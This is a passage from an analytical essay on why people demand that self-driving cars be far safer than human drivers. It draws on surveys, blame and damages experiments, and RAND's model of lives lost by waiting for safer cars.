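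American drivers certainly differ in how safe they are. Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019) cites insurers' figures for 2017, when motor vehicle crashes killed 26.3 of every 100,000 men aged 20 to 24 and 6.2 of every 100,000 women aged 60 to 64. The two rates differ by a factor of four, and the differences between individuals must be larger. But these figures don't give the distribution that the conversion needs, because they are deaths per head of population, which include passengers and pedestrians and also reflect how much each group travels.

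The average is also an odd benchmark because, as Goodall (2021) points out, national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving. A car that crashes at the average rate is therefore about as safe as a driver somewhere between drunk and sober, and a sober, attentive person may be right to think they drive more safely.

If a few drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people are safer than average, so the studies may have found less self-flattery than they seem to. Study 1 also gave people no way to say that they were worse than average, because its slider stopped at zero. In the exponential country, accurate drivers would give an average answer of 37% on that slider. The actual average was 63%, which still suggests flattery, though accurate drivers could also average 63% in a country where crashes were even more concentrated. Study 2 is better evidence, because accurate percentile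 ranks have to average about 50 whatever the distribution, and respondents averaged 72. Bonnefon, one of the researchers, reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 5% of the people who used this scale gave themselves 100 out of 100, the score for the best driver in the United States.

### Comparing the car with oneself

A high opinion of one's own driving can produce a high demand without any premium on machine harm. Let s be the number of times safer than the average driver that a person believes they are. If the average driver's risk is r, this person thinks their own risk is r/s. As before, w is the harm weight and m is the factor by which the person thinks the true machine risk exceeds the stated one. Someone choosing between driving and riding in the car then balances

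(r/s) × D = w × (m × r/k) × D, and therefore k = w × m × s.

For the median respondent in Study 1, s is 1/(1 − 0.66), or 2.9. This person could trust the official crash rate completely (m = 1), regard all deaths as equally bad (w = 1), and still refuse any car less than 2.9 times as safe as the average driver. If they are right about their own driving, switching to a car 10% safer than average would make them more than two and a half times as likely to crash. Their refusal is sensible given how safe they think they are, though they may be wrong about that.

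The demand on a human driver also contains s, so dividing the demand on the car by the demand on the human leaves w × m. Bonnefon writes that respondents who thought themselves about 10% safer than average were content with a car that was 10% safer, while those who rated themselves 70% to 95% above average wanted a car that would eliminate around 90% of accidents.

However, this pattern could arise even if respondents never compared the car with themselves. Respondents answered both questions on sliders of the same length with nearly the same labels. Anyone who tends to pick high numbers, or who tries to look consistent, will link the two answers whatever they believe about cars. The researchers varied the order of the questions, but that doesn't remove the problem.

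The regression results give a reason for caution that the paper does not discuss. The table below shows how many times lower the odds of acceptance were among respondents who rated themselves above the safety level on offer than among those who rated themselves below it. Odds are the number of people who accept for each one who refuses.

| Safety level on offer | Study 1, cars | Study 1, human drivers | Study 2, cars | Study 2, human drivers |
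|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| 75 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 |

In Study 1, people's opinion of their own driving predicted the safety they demanded of self-driving cars about as well as the safety they demanded of human drivers. In Study 2, it strongly predicted their demands on human drivers but only weakly predicted their demands on cars. The percentile scale seems to have weakened the link for cars, possibly because placing a machine among US drivers is less natural than ranking yourself against an Uber driver.

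The same regression complicates the claim of algorithm aversion. Shariff and colleagues report that, at all but the lowest safety levels, Study 2 respondents were less willing to ride in the car than with an equally safe human. But the coefficients they cite apply only to people who rated their own driving below the safety level on offer. At the 50th percentile, over 80% of respondents put themselves above that level, and their odds of accepting a human driver were about half their odds of accepting a car. They apparently dislike being driven by a median human even more than by an equally safe machine. Aversion to the car shows up clearly only when the alternative is a very good human driver.

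### Telling people that they overrate themselves

A correlation can't show whether rating their own driving highly makes people demand safer driving from others, so the researchers tried to change the self-ratings. In Study 3, about half of the participants read a short explanation of the better-than-average effect, with examples about looks, teaching and driving. Everyone then rated their own driving and gave the lowest percentile they would accept from either a self-driving car or a human driver.

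The explanation lowered people's average rating of themselves from 73 to 61. It also clearly lowered the safety they demanded of human drivers, but the safety they demanded of self-driving cars showed no statistically significant change.

Shariff and colleagues published the four average demands only as a graph, but the reported test statistics allow a rough estimate of them. If N people are split into two equal groups whose averages differ by d, and their answers have variance v, the statistic F is about N × d² / (4v). The gap of 11.1 points between cars and human drivers has F = 136.7, which puts the variance at about 434. The overall effect of the explanation has F = 29.7, which implies an average drop of 5.2 points. The difference between the two drops has F = 9.5, which implies that one was 5.9 points larger than the other. The explanation therefore lowered the demand by about 8 points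 for human drivers and 2 for cars.

| Average percentile | Not told about the effect | Told about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Own driving | 73 | 61 |
| Demanded of a human driver (reconstructed) | 72 | 64 |
| Demanded of a self-driving car (reconstructed) | 80 | 78 |

People who had not read the explanation wanted a human driver to be almost exactly as good as they thought they were themselves, and a self-driving car to be about 8 points better than that. Among those who had read it, the gap grew to about 14 points, because they lowered their standard for human drivers but barely lowered it for the car. The published gap of 11 points combines the two groups, so it overstates the ordinary difference.

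Self-flattery is therefore a good explanation of why people set a high bar for human drivers, but a poor one of why they set a high bar for self-driving cars. If people demanded a safe self-driving car mainly because they believed they drove so well themselves, shaking that belief should have lowered the demand by about 8 points, as it did for human drivers. In the reconstructed figures, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 5. A modest effect is still possible, but not one as large as the effect for human drivers.

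The drop for human drivers has other possible explanations. Participants read that people in general overrate their driving, which might have lowered their expectations of any human driver. Everyone in Study 3 also rated themselves first, and a participant who had just moved the slider down to 61 might feel inconsistent asking for 72 from an Uber driver, but not from a machine. Participants may also have rated themselves lower because the text implied that they should, while privately thinking as well of their driving as before. If so, Study 3 did not test what happens when people change their minds about themselves.

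The answers about self-driving cars were also much more scattered: the same statistics imply a standard deviation of about 25 points for cars and 17 for human drivers. A paragraph about overconfidence will not change the answers of participants who insist on perfection, or of enthusiasts who ask for almost nothing. The average of 80 for cars therefore shouldn't be read as the typical person's threshold, let alone the typical person's price.

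### The same pattern for licensing

Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed US drivers online and found the better-than-average effect, the tendency of people to rate themselves above average. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one if cost and everything else were equal, or allow the cars on public roads.

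The answer about public roads is the strangest. Comparing the car with yourself makes sense when it would replace you, but a law that allows self-driving cars lets them replace other drivers too. Someone who claims to drive better than three quarters of those drivers should welcome cars that are only slightly better than average, because they would make the surrounding traffic safer even if that person never bought one. People who set their own skill as the standard for all cars on public roads are either not thinking about whom the cars would replace or expressing a general wish for very safe machines.

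If people compare self-driving cars with the drivers around them, those who think local driving is bad should be more favorable to self-driving cars. Rafe and Das tested this in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, using a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults from August 2024. Respondents said how big a problem their community had with speeding, aggressive driving, drunk driving, driving under the influence of marijuana, cellphone use, and danger to cyclists and pedestrians. They also said whether AI would drive someone from one place to another better or worse than a human would.

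Concern about local driving made almost no difference overall to how people rated AI driving. Among people with similar attitudes to AI, each unit of concern went with a rating 0.037 points higher on a four-point scale. But worried people also tended to view AI in general less favourably, which lowered their rating by 0.025 points per unit of concern. The sum, 0.012, is not distinguishable from zero. General attitude to AI mattered far more, at 0.338 points per unit.

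Even the small positive effect may have little to do with cars. Rafe and Das repeated the analysis for other tasks and found that people who worried about local driving also rated AI higher at writing news stories, and the effect was larger than for driving. Road safety has no clear bearing on how well AI writes news, so the worry probably reflects some broader attitude. The data come from one survey, conducted once, and the researchers found that a very weak unmeasured influence would be enough to eliminate the negative effect. They also measured opinions about AI's ability, not willingness to ride. Still, the result fits the idea that people judge self-driving cars by their own driving or by their feelings about AI, and hardly at all by the human drivers the cars would replace.

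Rafe and Das also say Shariff and colleagues traced the demand for safety to greater moral outrage over harm caused by machines. None of the three studies measured outrage. Participants answered questions about rides, and no one in the scenarios got hurt.

### What the gap between cars and human drivers includes

The comparison with a human driver removes most of the effect of self-flattery and leaves a gap of around 8 percentile points, which reflects w × m in the formula plus anything else that people like about a human driver. Shariff and colleagues suggest that participants saw advantages in human drivers other than safety. A small advantage would be enough to explain the gap. The lifetime chance of dying in a US traffic crash was 1 in 572 in 2017, or about 1 in 34,000 a year over 60 years of travel. At $14.2 million per death, that risk is worth about $410 a year. If people want the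 car to be 1.5 times as safe as the human driver, a preference for human company worth about $140 a year, or less than 40 cents a day, would explain the whole difference with w and m both equal to 1.

Doubt that the car drives as well as a human is at least as likely an explanation as algorithm aversion. In a 2021 YouGov poll, 62% of Americans trusted a human driver to make better choices than a self-driving car in a high-risk situation, and only 18% trusted the car more. Someone who refuses the car for this reason isn't showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they don't believe the algorithm performs as well.

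The wording of Study 2 may also have pushed people towards high numbers for the car. The question was how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would "choose to buy one". The example given was the percentage by which the car would cut a lifetime risk of death of 1 in 600, but respondents had to answer in percentile ranks of drivers they would ride with. The top of the slider was labelled "Only if it were 100% safe". A respondent could reasonably take 90 to mean 90% fewer deaths, better than 90% of drivers, or nearly perfect.

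The timing probably also widened the gap. The researchers ran Study 3 on 22 May 2018. That March, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona and a driver had died in a Tesla, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. In a later Pew Research Center survey, 63% of US adults still would not want to ride in one. But in 2018 nearly everyone was imagining the ride, whereas Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* lists paid robotaxi services by several companies. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could differ substantially from their survey answers, and mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after the car started moving.

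All three studies asked about the respondent's own ride, which is the most serious limit on using them to put a price on harm. Pedestrians are not deciding whether to ride, and the car replaces some other driver, so overrating their own driving gives them no reason to ask for more safety. In the formula, s falls to 1 for them. A regulator who used the 80th percentile as a licensing standard would make bystanders wait for safer traffic because passengers think highly of their own driving.

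## Experiments on how people judge harm done by machines

The most direct way to look for a harm weight (w) is to describe a crash that has already happened and vary only whether a person or a machine was driving. But most experiments of this kind measure blame or severity on rating scales, and those ratings cannot be converted into w.

### The same crash with a different driver

Peng Liu, who led the Tianjin survey, ran an experiment of this kind with Du and Xu in 2019. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reports that people felt worse about a crash when a self-driving car rather than a human driver had caused it, found it less acceptable and rated it as more serious, even when the victim died in both versions. The injury was the same in those cases, so something else must explain the difference in how serious people thought the crash was.

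Liu and Du followed this with four experiments on semi-automated cars, where a person and an automated system share the driving. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants again judged the crash more severe when the automation caused it, whether the victim was injured or killed. They also thought the victim should receive more compensation. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed data from one of the four experiments, in which 325 Chinese participants read a news report about a fatal crash.

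| Rating from 1 to 10 | Person caused the crash | Automation caused the crash | Difference in standard deviations | Chance that a random rating of the automation is the higher one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feeling | 7.04 | 7.81 | 0.42 | 62% |
| Blame | 7.42 | 7.92 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Causal responsibility | 7.22 | 7.90 | 0.36 | 60% |

The last column converts the effect sizes to percentages, assuming that the ratings follow a bell curve. A figure of 50% would mean no bias, so the differences from 50% show that the bias exists, but most of the variation in blame has nothing to do with whether a person or a machine was driving.

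The ratio of 7.92 to 7.42 is not a valid harm weight. The scale starts at 1, and a participant who gives a 10 for one death can't give a higher rating for two. The wording also differed between versions. Participants rated "the driver" in one and "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together in the other, and some may be readier to blame a company than a private person.

Liu and Du think the extra blame comes partly from the stronger negative feelings that a machine-caused crash arouses. In the imagined taxi rides, Liu and colleagues found that lower trust, not fear, explained why people accepted less risk from a machine. The two findings are compatible. When people decide whether a risk is acceptable, they are judging crashes that might still happen, so trust matters a great deal, while blame for a past crash leaves more room for anger.

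Even a past crash can change what people expect, though. If a tired driver hits someone, we learn little about other drivers. If a self-driving car hits someone, every car with the same software may have the same fault. Suppose that hearing of one machine-caused death leads a person to expect x further deaths from the same fault, and that a human-caused death has no such effect. The crash will then seem worse by a factor of

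apparent weight = w × (1 + x).

With x = 0.5, someone who thinks all deaths are equally bad (w = 1) would still treat the machine's crash as 1.5 times as bad. Researchers can't separate w from x using a severity rating, just as they can't separate w from distrust using a safety ratio.

### When the person and the car both make a mistake

Liu and Du's participants blamed the machine more, but Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, found the opposite. They described crashes that killed a pedestrian, in cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each of which could be a person or a machine. Either the main driver was steering safely and the backup driver swerved into the pedestrian, or the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100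 on blame and, in the first three studies, on how much that driver had caused the death.

When only one driver had made a mistake, participants in the first two studies rated that driver about 60 points higher than the other. Whether that driver was a person or a machine changed the rating by only two or three points. When both had made a mistake, the person got more of the blame in all five studies, but the gap varied greatly.

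| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the person, in points out of 100 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written cases, including cars with two human or two machine drivers | 786 | 16.9 | 14.7 to 19.2 |
| 2. Written cases | 382 | 17.5 | 14.5 to 20.5 |
| 3. The car kills five pedestrians when it could have killed one | 389 | 3.6 | 1.9 to 5.2 |
| 4. Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 | 6.5 to 15.0 |
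| 5. Mock newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 | 0.9 to 4.3 |

The ranges come from the published standard errors. Study 5 repeated Study 4 with a better sample, and the gap fell by three quarters. Awad and colleagues present this as a replication, and the effect did go in the same direction, but a gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak evidence for their warning that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers.

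Blame for a machine drops more when a person shares the driving. In Study 2, the industry (participants rated either the car or the company behind it) scored 75.6 for blame when a fully automated car failed to swerve. It scored 59.5 when the machine was driving and a person was supposed to supervise, and 48.5 when the person was driving and the machine was the backup. Part of this drop is fair, because in the shared cars the person had made a mistake too.

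The finding that people blame human drivers more applies to driver assistance. It doesn't contradict a premium on harm done by a self-driving car, which has no human driver to blame. Rachlinski and Wistrich reviewed the other experiments and noticed the same divide: people tend to be harder on the machine when it drives alone, while studies of shared control mostly show people blaming the human as much as the machine, or more.

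Liu and Du are a partial exception, since a person and an automated system shared the driving in their study and participants still blamed the automation more. However, only one party caused the crash, and in such cases the American studies found almost no difference between blame for people and for machines. The remaining disagreement is half a point on a ten-point scale, which could be due to the country or to having participants rate the system and its manufacturer as one.

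### Crashes that were bad luck

People judge self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers even when the driver could do nothing to prevent the accident, which suggests that they don't blame machines only for making mistakes. Chu and colleagues describe an experiment by Hidalgo and others with four such accidents. In two of them a pedestrian or a dog ran in front of the car, and in the other two a falling tree set off the crash. Between 150 and 200 Americans judged each version. They rated the same action as more harmful when a driverless car performed it, and they held the car more responsible. Liu, Du and Xu had also found harsher judgments of self-driving cars that had not caused the crash. Chu and colleagues then wrote a new crash scenario and found the bias in human participants again.

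Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a driving-simulator study by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which another car clearly caused an accident. Participants who drove the car themselves blamed the other car, but those using the automated system blamed the system.

A plausible explanation is that people expect machines to be better than humans at certain things and blame them for falling short. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Blame Game*, gave 206 participants 18 short accounts of incidents, ranging from near misses to major accidents, and found a double standard against the automated car. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that this held in five of six scenarios and reversed sharply in the sixth. A follow-up experiment traced the reversal to foresight, as people blamed the human more when a human was more likely to have seen the incident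 coming. The two papers probably draw on the same initial study, so they shouldn't be counted as separate evidence of the double standard.

This makes it hard to read blame as a price on harm, because a fixed weight on machine-caused harm would apply in all six scenarios. People seem instead to compare the driver's performance with what they think that kind of driver can manage, and their ideas about machines may be wrong. For example, they may think a camera can't be dazzled.

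In their first study, Rachlinski and Wistrich presented 531 trial judges in Minnesota, Texas and Ohio with a lawsuit against a taxi company. Glare from a mirrored building had blinded either the human driver or the sensors of a self-driving taxi, which then hit a jaywalking pedestrian who was glancing at her phone. The judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates. On average, they assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. The difference, about 0.37 standard deviations, is close to what Liu and Du found among the Chinese public.

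A difference of nine percentage points in fault can decide a case, because in these states a pedestrian who is more than half to blame gets nothing. When the car was a self-driving taxi, 67% of the judges would have let the pedestrian recover some money, compared with 51% when a person was driving.

Some of the judges in Minnesota and Texas read a version that gave the driver a name. On average, they assigned 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie, compared with 52% to the self-driving taxi. Average fault did not differ significantly among the three names, or between Bonnie and the taxi. But the judges were significantly more likely to assign at least half the fault to Bonnie than to Brad. The machine's penalty ranges from 5 to 13 percentage points depending on the driver's name, so "the human driver" is not a neutral baseline.

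Studies also disagree because some ask about the driver and others about the decision. *Humans, machines, and double standards* separates the moral evaluation of an action from blame for the agent. One set of studies by Li, Malle and others used dilemmas where a car can swerve to kill one person instead of five. Participants approved of swerving whether a person or a machine chose it, but held the machine more responsible for the choice. Neither answer measures how bad they thought the death was.

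### What judges award for the same injury

Rachlinski and Wistrich's second study comes closer to measuring w than any of the ratings, because damages have no upper limit and one award can be meaningfully described as twice another. The researchers asked 436 judges from Ohio, Texas, New York, the US federal courts and Canada to set damages for a pedestrian hit by a taxi in a crosswalk. She had neck and back strain, a severe concussion and lasting memory problems. The taxi company had accepted full liability, and the two sides had already settled her medical bills and lost wages. The judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering, which by law depend on the injury and not on who was driving. About a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many because they wanted more information.

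| Award | Human-driven taxi | Self-driving taxi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $256,000 | $330,000 | 1.29 |
| Median | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1.00 |
| 90th percentile | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | 1.33 |
| Average of fourth roots, converted back to dollars | $81,000 | $116,000 | 1.43 |

If an award measures how bad the judge thinks the injury is, each ratio is an estimate of w. The median judge shows no premium. The average does, but a few very large awards strongly influence it. To reduce that influence, the researchers ran their main statistical test on the fourth root of each award, and the difference was clearly significant. The last row of the table undoes the fourth root. A rough margin of error from the same test runs from about 1.1 to 1.8.

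Part of the difference comes from the judges who awarded nothing, who numbered 21 when a person was driving and 9 when the taxi drove itself. The premium also seems to depend on politics. Among judges who identified as Republicans, the average award rose from $172,000 for the human-driven taxi to $365,000 for the self-driving one, a ratio of 2.1. Among Democrats it rose from $409,000 to $430,000, a ratio of 1.05. These groups are small (86 and 135 judges), and the difference between them only just reached significance. Still, the Republicans' average award for the self-driving taxi was lower than the Democrats' for the human-driven one. The apparent surcharge on machines could equally be a discount for human drivers, because either would produce the same ratio.

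Rachlinski and Wistrich offer several explanations, some of which don't involve giving more weight to harm. Judges may have imagined that the self-driving taxi was going faster, since human drivers often brake at the last moment. Or they may have wanted to punish the company for a fault they considered less excusable, and did so through the award, the only figure they controlled. Mock jurors are known to do this. The company's wealth can't be the reason, because the same company owned both taxis. All of these awards are hypothetical, and juries deciding real cases may behave differently.

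### Trading deaths against deaths

In the Dutch experiment by Huang and colleagues, people chose between transport policies with different numbers of deaths from human-driven and self-driving cars. The choices included the total deaths, so respondents had less reason to treat each death as a sign of more, and x should be near zero. The published standard errors give the following ranges for w.

| Cause of death | w when respondents saw current figures | w when respondents saw an expert forecast |
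|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 1.54 (1.31 to 1.77) | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.34) |
| Deliberate misuse, such as hacking | 2.22 (1.89 to 2.55) | 1.71 (1.38 to 2.03) |

The ranges are probably a little too narrow, because they treat each person's six choices as independent.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the forecast lowered the weights mainly through the Weber effect, in which a change from a low starting point seems larger than the same change from a high one. For example, an increase from zero to ten deaths seems larger than an increase from 600 to 610.

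The travel-time figures complicate this explanation. People who saw current figures would accept about 2.3 deaths from technical failure for each percentage point cut from travel time, while those who saw a forecast would accept only about 1.8. Measured against travel time, then, w fell because conventional deaths counted for more, while deaths from technical failure counted for no less than before. Travel time is an unreliable measure here, since its weight in the second group is imprecise and most of the forecasts already included shorter journeys. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that w fell because people minded machine deaths less.

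The researchers conclude that the Dutch public would accept self-driving cars that cut deaths by half (k = 2). Their estimates give deaths from technical failures a weight of 1.54 and deaths from misuse a weight of 2.22, so the conclusion holds if misuse causes no more than about two thirds of the remaining deaths.

Using the US government's value of a statistical life, a weight of 1.5 puts the price of a death by machine at $21.3 million, compared with $63.9 million for the weight of 4.5 that the Tianjin survey seems to imply. With the lower weight, a car would have to be 33% safer than human drivers to be acceptable, rather than 78% safer.

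The judges' awards and the Dutch choices both suggest a premium of between zero and 50% for ordinary failures. This agreement calls for some caution because one experiment concerned pain and suffering after a non-fatal injury and the other concerned deaths across a whole country. Neither shows how much people would pay for a safer ride. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, found that people would pay for technology that lets a self-driving car detect a collision and respond properly afterwards. But he asked about conduct after a crash, and his result doesn't compare self-driving cars with human drivers.

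### A product that was meant to protect

A much larger weight seems to follow from work by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) on betrayal aversion, which is a stronger reaction to harm from a product that was supposed to protect. In one of their choices, people accepted an extra one-percentage-point risk that a vaccine would not work in order to avoid a 0.01% risk that the vaccine itself would harm them. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the person treats 0.01% of one as at least as bad as 1% of the other:

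0.01% × w ≥ 1%, and therefore w ≥ 100.

Applied to deaths, a weight of 100 would mean valuing one caused by a vaccine at $1.42 billion.

The figure depends on how often a failed vaccine leads to serious harm, since people without protection don't always catch the disease, and those who do don't always suffer badly. If q is the chance that a failed vaccine leads to harm as bad as the direct harm, the result becomes w ≥ 100q. So w is at least 100 if everyone with a failed vaccine suffers that harm, and at least 10 if one in ten does. If only one in a hundred does, the choice requires no premium.

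People may also be reacting to the possibility of betrayal rather than to how likely it is. Someone who would make the same choice at a risk of 0.001% has a weight of at least 1,000 by this arithmetic, though their feelings about vaccines are no different. If the weight grows tenfold each time the experimenter makes the risk ten times smaller, it does not measure a stable exchange rate.

Rachlinski and Wistrich list betrayal aversion among the possible reasons the judges were harsher on the self-driving taxi. This explanation would fit passengers best, since they may have chosen the car because its makers promised safety. A pedestrian in a crosswalk hasn't relied on the car for protection in that way. The vaccine choice compares two ways a product can fail people, so it provides no direct evidence of how people judge machines compared with human drivers.

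### From a reaction to a rate

Krügel reviews the philosophical objections to using experiments like these as a guide for self-driving cars. Most were aimed at dilemmas about whom a car should kill, but several also apply here. Gut feelings about a short story may not carry over to real life. Surveys collect preferences rather than the reasons an ethical argument needs. Most participants have little experience of self-driving cars and may change their minds when they get some. Krügel replies that the public bears the risks of traffic and should have a say in how they are distributed.

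That is a fair point about whom to ask, but it also matters what we ask them. In the blame experiments and the damages study, each participant judged only one version of the crash, so they never saw that they were treating the same injury differently. Some would probably stand by the difference and others would be embarrassed by it. If the judges had noticed that they were harder on Bonnie than on Brad, none of them would have proposed a higher legal rate for harm done by women. Before anyone turns the machine's penalty into a legal rate, people should at least see both versions and be able to explain or correct the difference.

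People may have good reasons for judging machines more harshly. Chu and colleagues mention reasonable doubt about an unfamiliar technology, a higher standard for machines that lack human limitations, and useful pressure on manufacturers to improve. A person could hold any of these views and still think the victim's death is equally bad whether a human or a machine caused it.

Asking a language model instead of the public would not avoid the problem. In 2023, Chu and colleagues gave Liu and Du's news report to two OpenAI models, in about 90 separate chats for each version of the crash. GPT-3.5 showed no significant bias, but GPT-4's average blame rating was 9.01 for the automation and its manufacturer and 8.30 for the human driver. That gap of 0.71 is somewhat larger than the 0.50 among people. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and newer ones may answer differently. But a model trained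 on human writing can pick up the human reaction, so its agreement isn't independent evidence that the reaction is right.

Finally, a story about a crash leaves out the crashes that didn't happen. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, point out that people's attitudes form mainly around failures, however long a car has driven without one. In the earlier example, human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region where a self-driving fleet would kill 40. Researchers can write a news report about any of the 40, and readers will be angry on that victim's behalf, but they can't write one about the 60 who would survive, because nobody knows who they are.

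## Models of the lives lost by waiting for safer cars

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, built a model to estimate how many lives safer cars would save. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared three rules for the United States, which would let people buy self-driving cars once the cars were 10% (k = 1.11), 75% (k = 4) or 90% (k = 10) safer than the average human driver. Waiting for the 75% or 90% threshold did not save more lives in the long run under any of the conditions they tried in the model. At best, waiting made little difference, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

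### How the model works

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly deaths with and without self-driving cars. The user, not the model, decides how fast travel would grow without self-driving cars, how the safety of other cars changes, how soon and how widely self-driving cars spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at launch and later, and whether cars already sold can receive improvements.

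The researchers ran 500 scenarios. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in "nearly all conditions" in the short term and in all of them in the long term. These results are counts of scenarios and can't be read as probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each scenario is.

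RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) details two of the scenarios. It also discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company, a connection that RAND says did not influence the work.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Percent safer at launch | 10% | 90% |
| Year the cars are 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
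| Time from launch to 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A much simpler calculation reproduces both totals. Let N be the number of people human drivers would kill in a year, a the share of miles that self-driving cars drive, and p how much safer they are. Then

lives saved in a year = N × a × p.

If a and p rise linearly between RAND's figures and every car gets the latest software, the totals are 1.11 million and 570,000 with N at 53,000. N is higher than the roughly 37,000 people human drivers killed in 2016 because RAND's scenario assumes that travel and deaths would grow. This simplified calculation doesn't replace the full model, but it makes it easy to change one assumption at a time.

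| Scenario in the sketch | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Early release | 1,110,000 |
| Late release | 570,000 |
| Release in 2035 at 90% safer, after improvement without deployment | 760,000 |
| Release in 2020, but the cars never get more than 10% safer | 130,000 |
| Release in 2020, a ban from 2025 to 2045, then a relaunch at 90% safer | 400,000 |

Only about 7% of the lives that early release saves are saved before 2035. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers prevent few deaths, and if they never improved, waiting would be much better. The case for early release is that it gives the cars time to become common before they are very safe.

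### What refusal implies about the harm weight

Suppose a regulator refuses cars whose risk is a fraction ρ of the human risk, so that ρ = 1/k. If human drivers kill H people, the cars would kill ρH. Someone who refuses the cars only because of the harm must think that

w × ρH ≥ H, and therefore w ≥ 1/ρ.

For example, if human drivers kill 4,000 people a year and self-driving cars would kill 3,600, refusing the self-driving cars means 400 more deaths a year and implies a harm weight of at least 1.11. If the self-driving cars would kill 1,000, refusing them means 3,000 more deaths a year and implies a weight of at least 4. At $14.2 million per life, the first refusal costs $5.7 billion a year and the second $42.6 billion.

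These are lower bounds on the weight. A regulator who refuses a car that is 10% safer could have a weight of 1.2 or 50. Accepting a car gives an upper bound, so a regulator who refuses a car that is 10% safer but accepts one that is 75% safer has a weight between 1.11 and 4.

But the calculation covers only one year, and a regulator who refuses the cars today also delays everything that follows. The sketch gives the following deaths through 2070.

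| | Human-caused deaths avoided | Machine-caused deaths | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 1,272,000 | 159,000 | 1,113,000 |
| Late release | 636,000 | 64,000 | 572,000 |

Early release avoids 636,000 more deaths by human drivers and causes 95,000 more by machines. To prefer late release because of the deaths by machines alone, a person would have to count each one as more than 636/95, or about 6.7, deaths by human drivers. The Tianjin survey seems to imply a weight of 4.5. Someone with that weight would refuse a car that is 10% safer if they looked only at the first year, but should want early release if they believe RAND's scenario, in which the cars do the most harm per mile while there are few of them.

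The same reasoning can justify releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised this possibility, on the grounds that early use might improve the cars faster. In the sketch, launching a year earlier with cars that are 10% more dangerous for that year causes about 50 extra deaths at first but saves more than 30,000 lives by 2070. The people who die in the first year do not benefit later, and some would be pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

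Who dies can also matter within a single year. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites an argument by Lin that fewer deaths overall might still be unacceptable if more cyclists died. If the 3,600 deaths included 200 more cyclists than before, a regulator could reject the cars to protect cyclists, even if it considered a death caused by a machine no worse than any other. The inequality holds only if the cars reduce the risk for everyone, or if the regulator cares only about the total number of deaths.

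### Backlash after early crashes

Liu and colleagues object that the 10% rule could backfire because the cars would still cause many crashes, people would overreact, and fewer would adopt the technology. In the sketch, self-driving cars would be killing about 3,400 people a year, or nine a day, five years after launch, while preventing about 1,900 other deaths. The sketch's straight-line growth probably puts too many cars on the road that early, but even a tenth as many deaths would be nearly one a day. In 2018, Americans' fear of the cars rose by ten percentage points after two widely reported deaths.

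Kalra shares this concern. She told RAND that a major backlash could halt the industry and lead to "potentially the greatest loss of life over time", and that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The 2017 report also ends by suggesting a middle ground, but this does not come from its model, which has no input linking crashes to adoption. A user who expects a backlash has to enter slower adoption by hand.

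Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* mentions the fear that the technology could be "put on ice for 20 years". In the sketch, if such a ban began in 2025, early release would save about 400,000 lives, fewer than late release. Assuming that late release carried no risk of a ban, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a ban was above about three in four.

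But a regulator can also wait a year or two instead of twenty. Each year of delay to the whole early path adds about 38,000 deaths by 2070, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a 20-year ban by more than about five percentage points. A regulator who thinks that all deaths are equally bad (w = 1) could therefore reasonably refuse cars that are 10% safer. That refusal would depend on a forecast of how the public will react, and the regulator should allow the cars if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

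The backlash may come from distrust or from a belief that deaths caused by machines are worse. If it comes from that belief, a regulator who gives in to the backlash indirectly applies the extra weight the public gives to harm done by machines.

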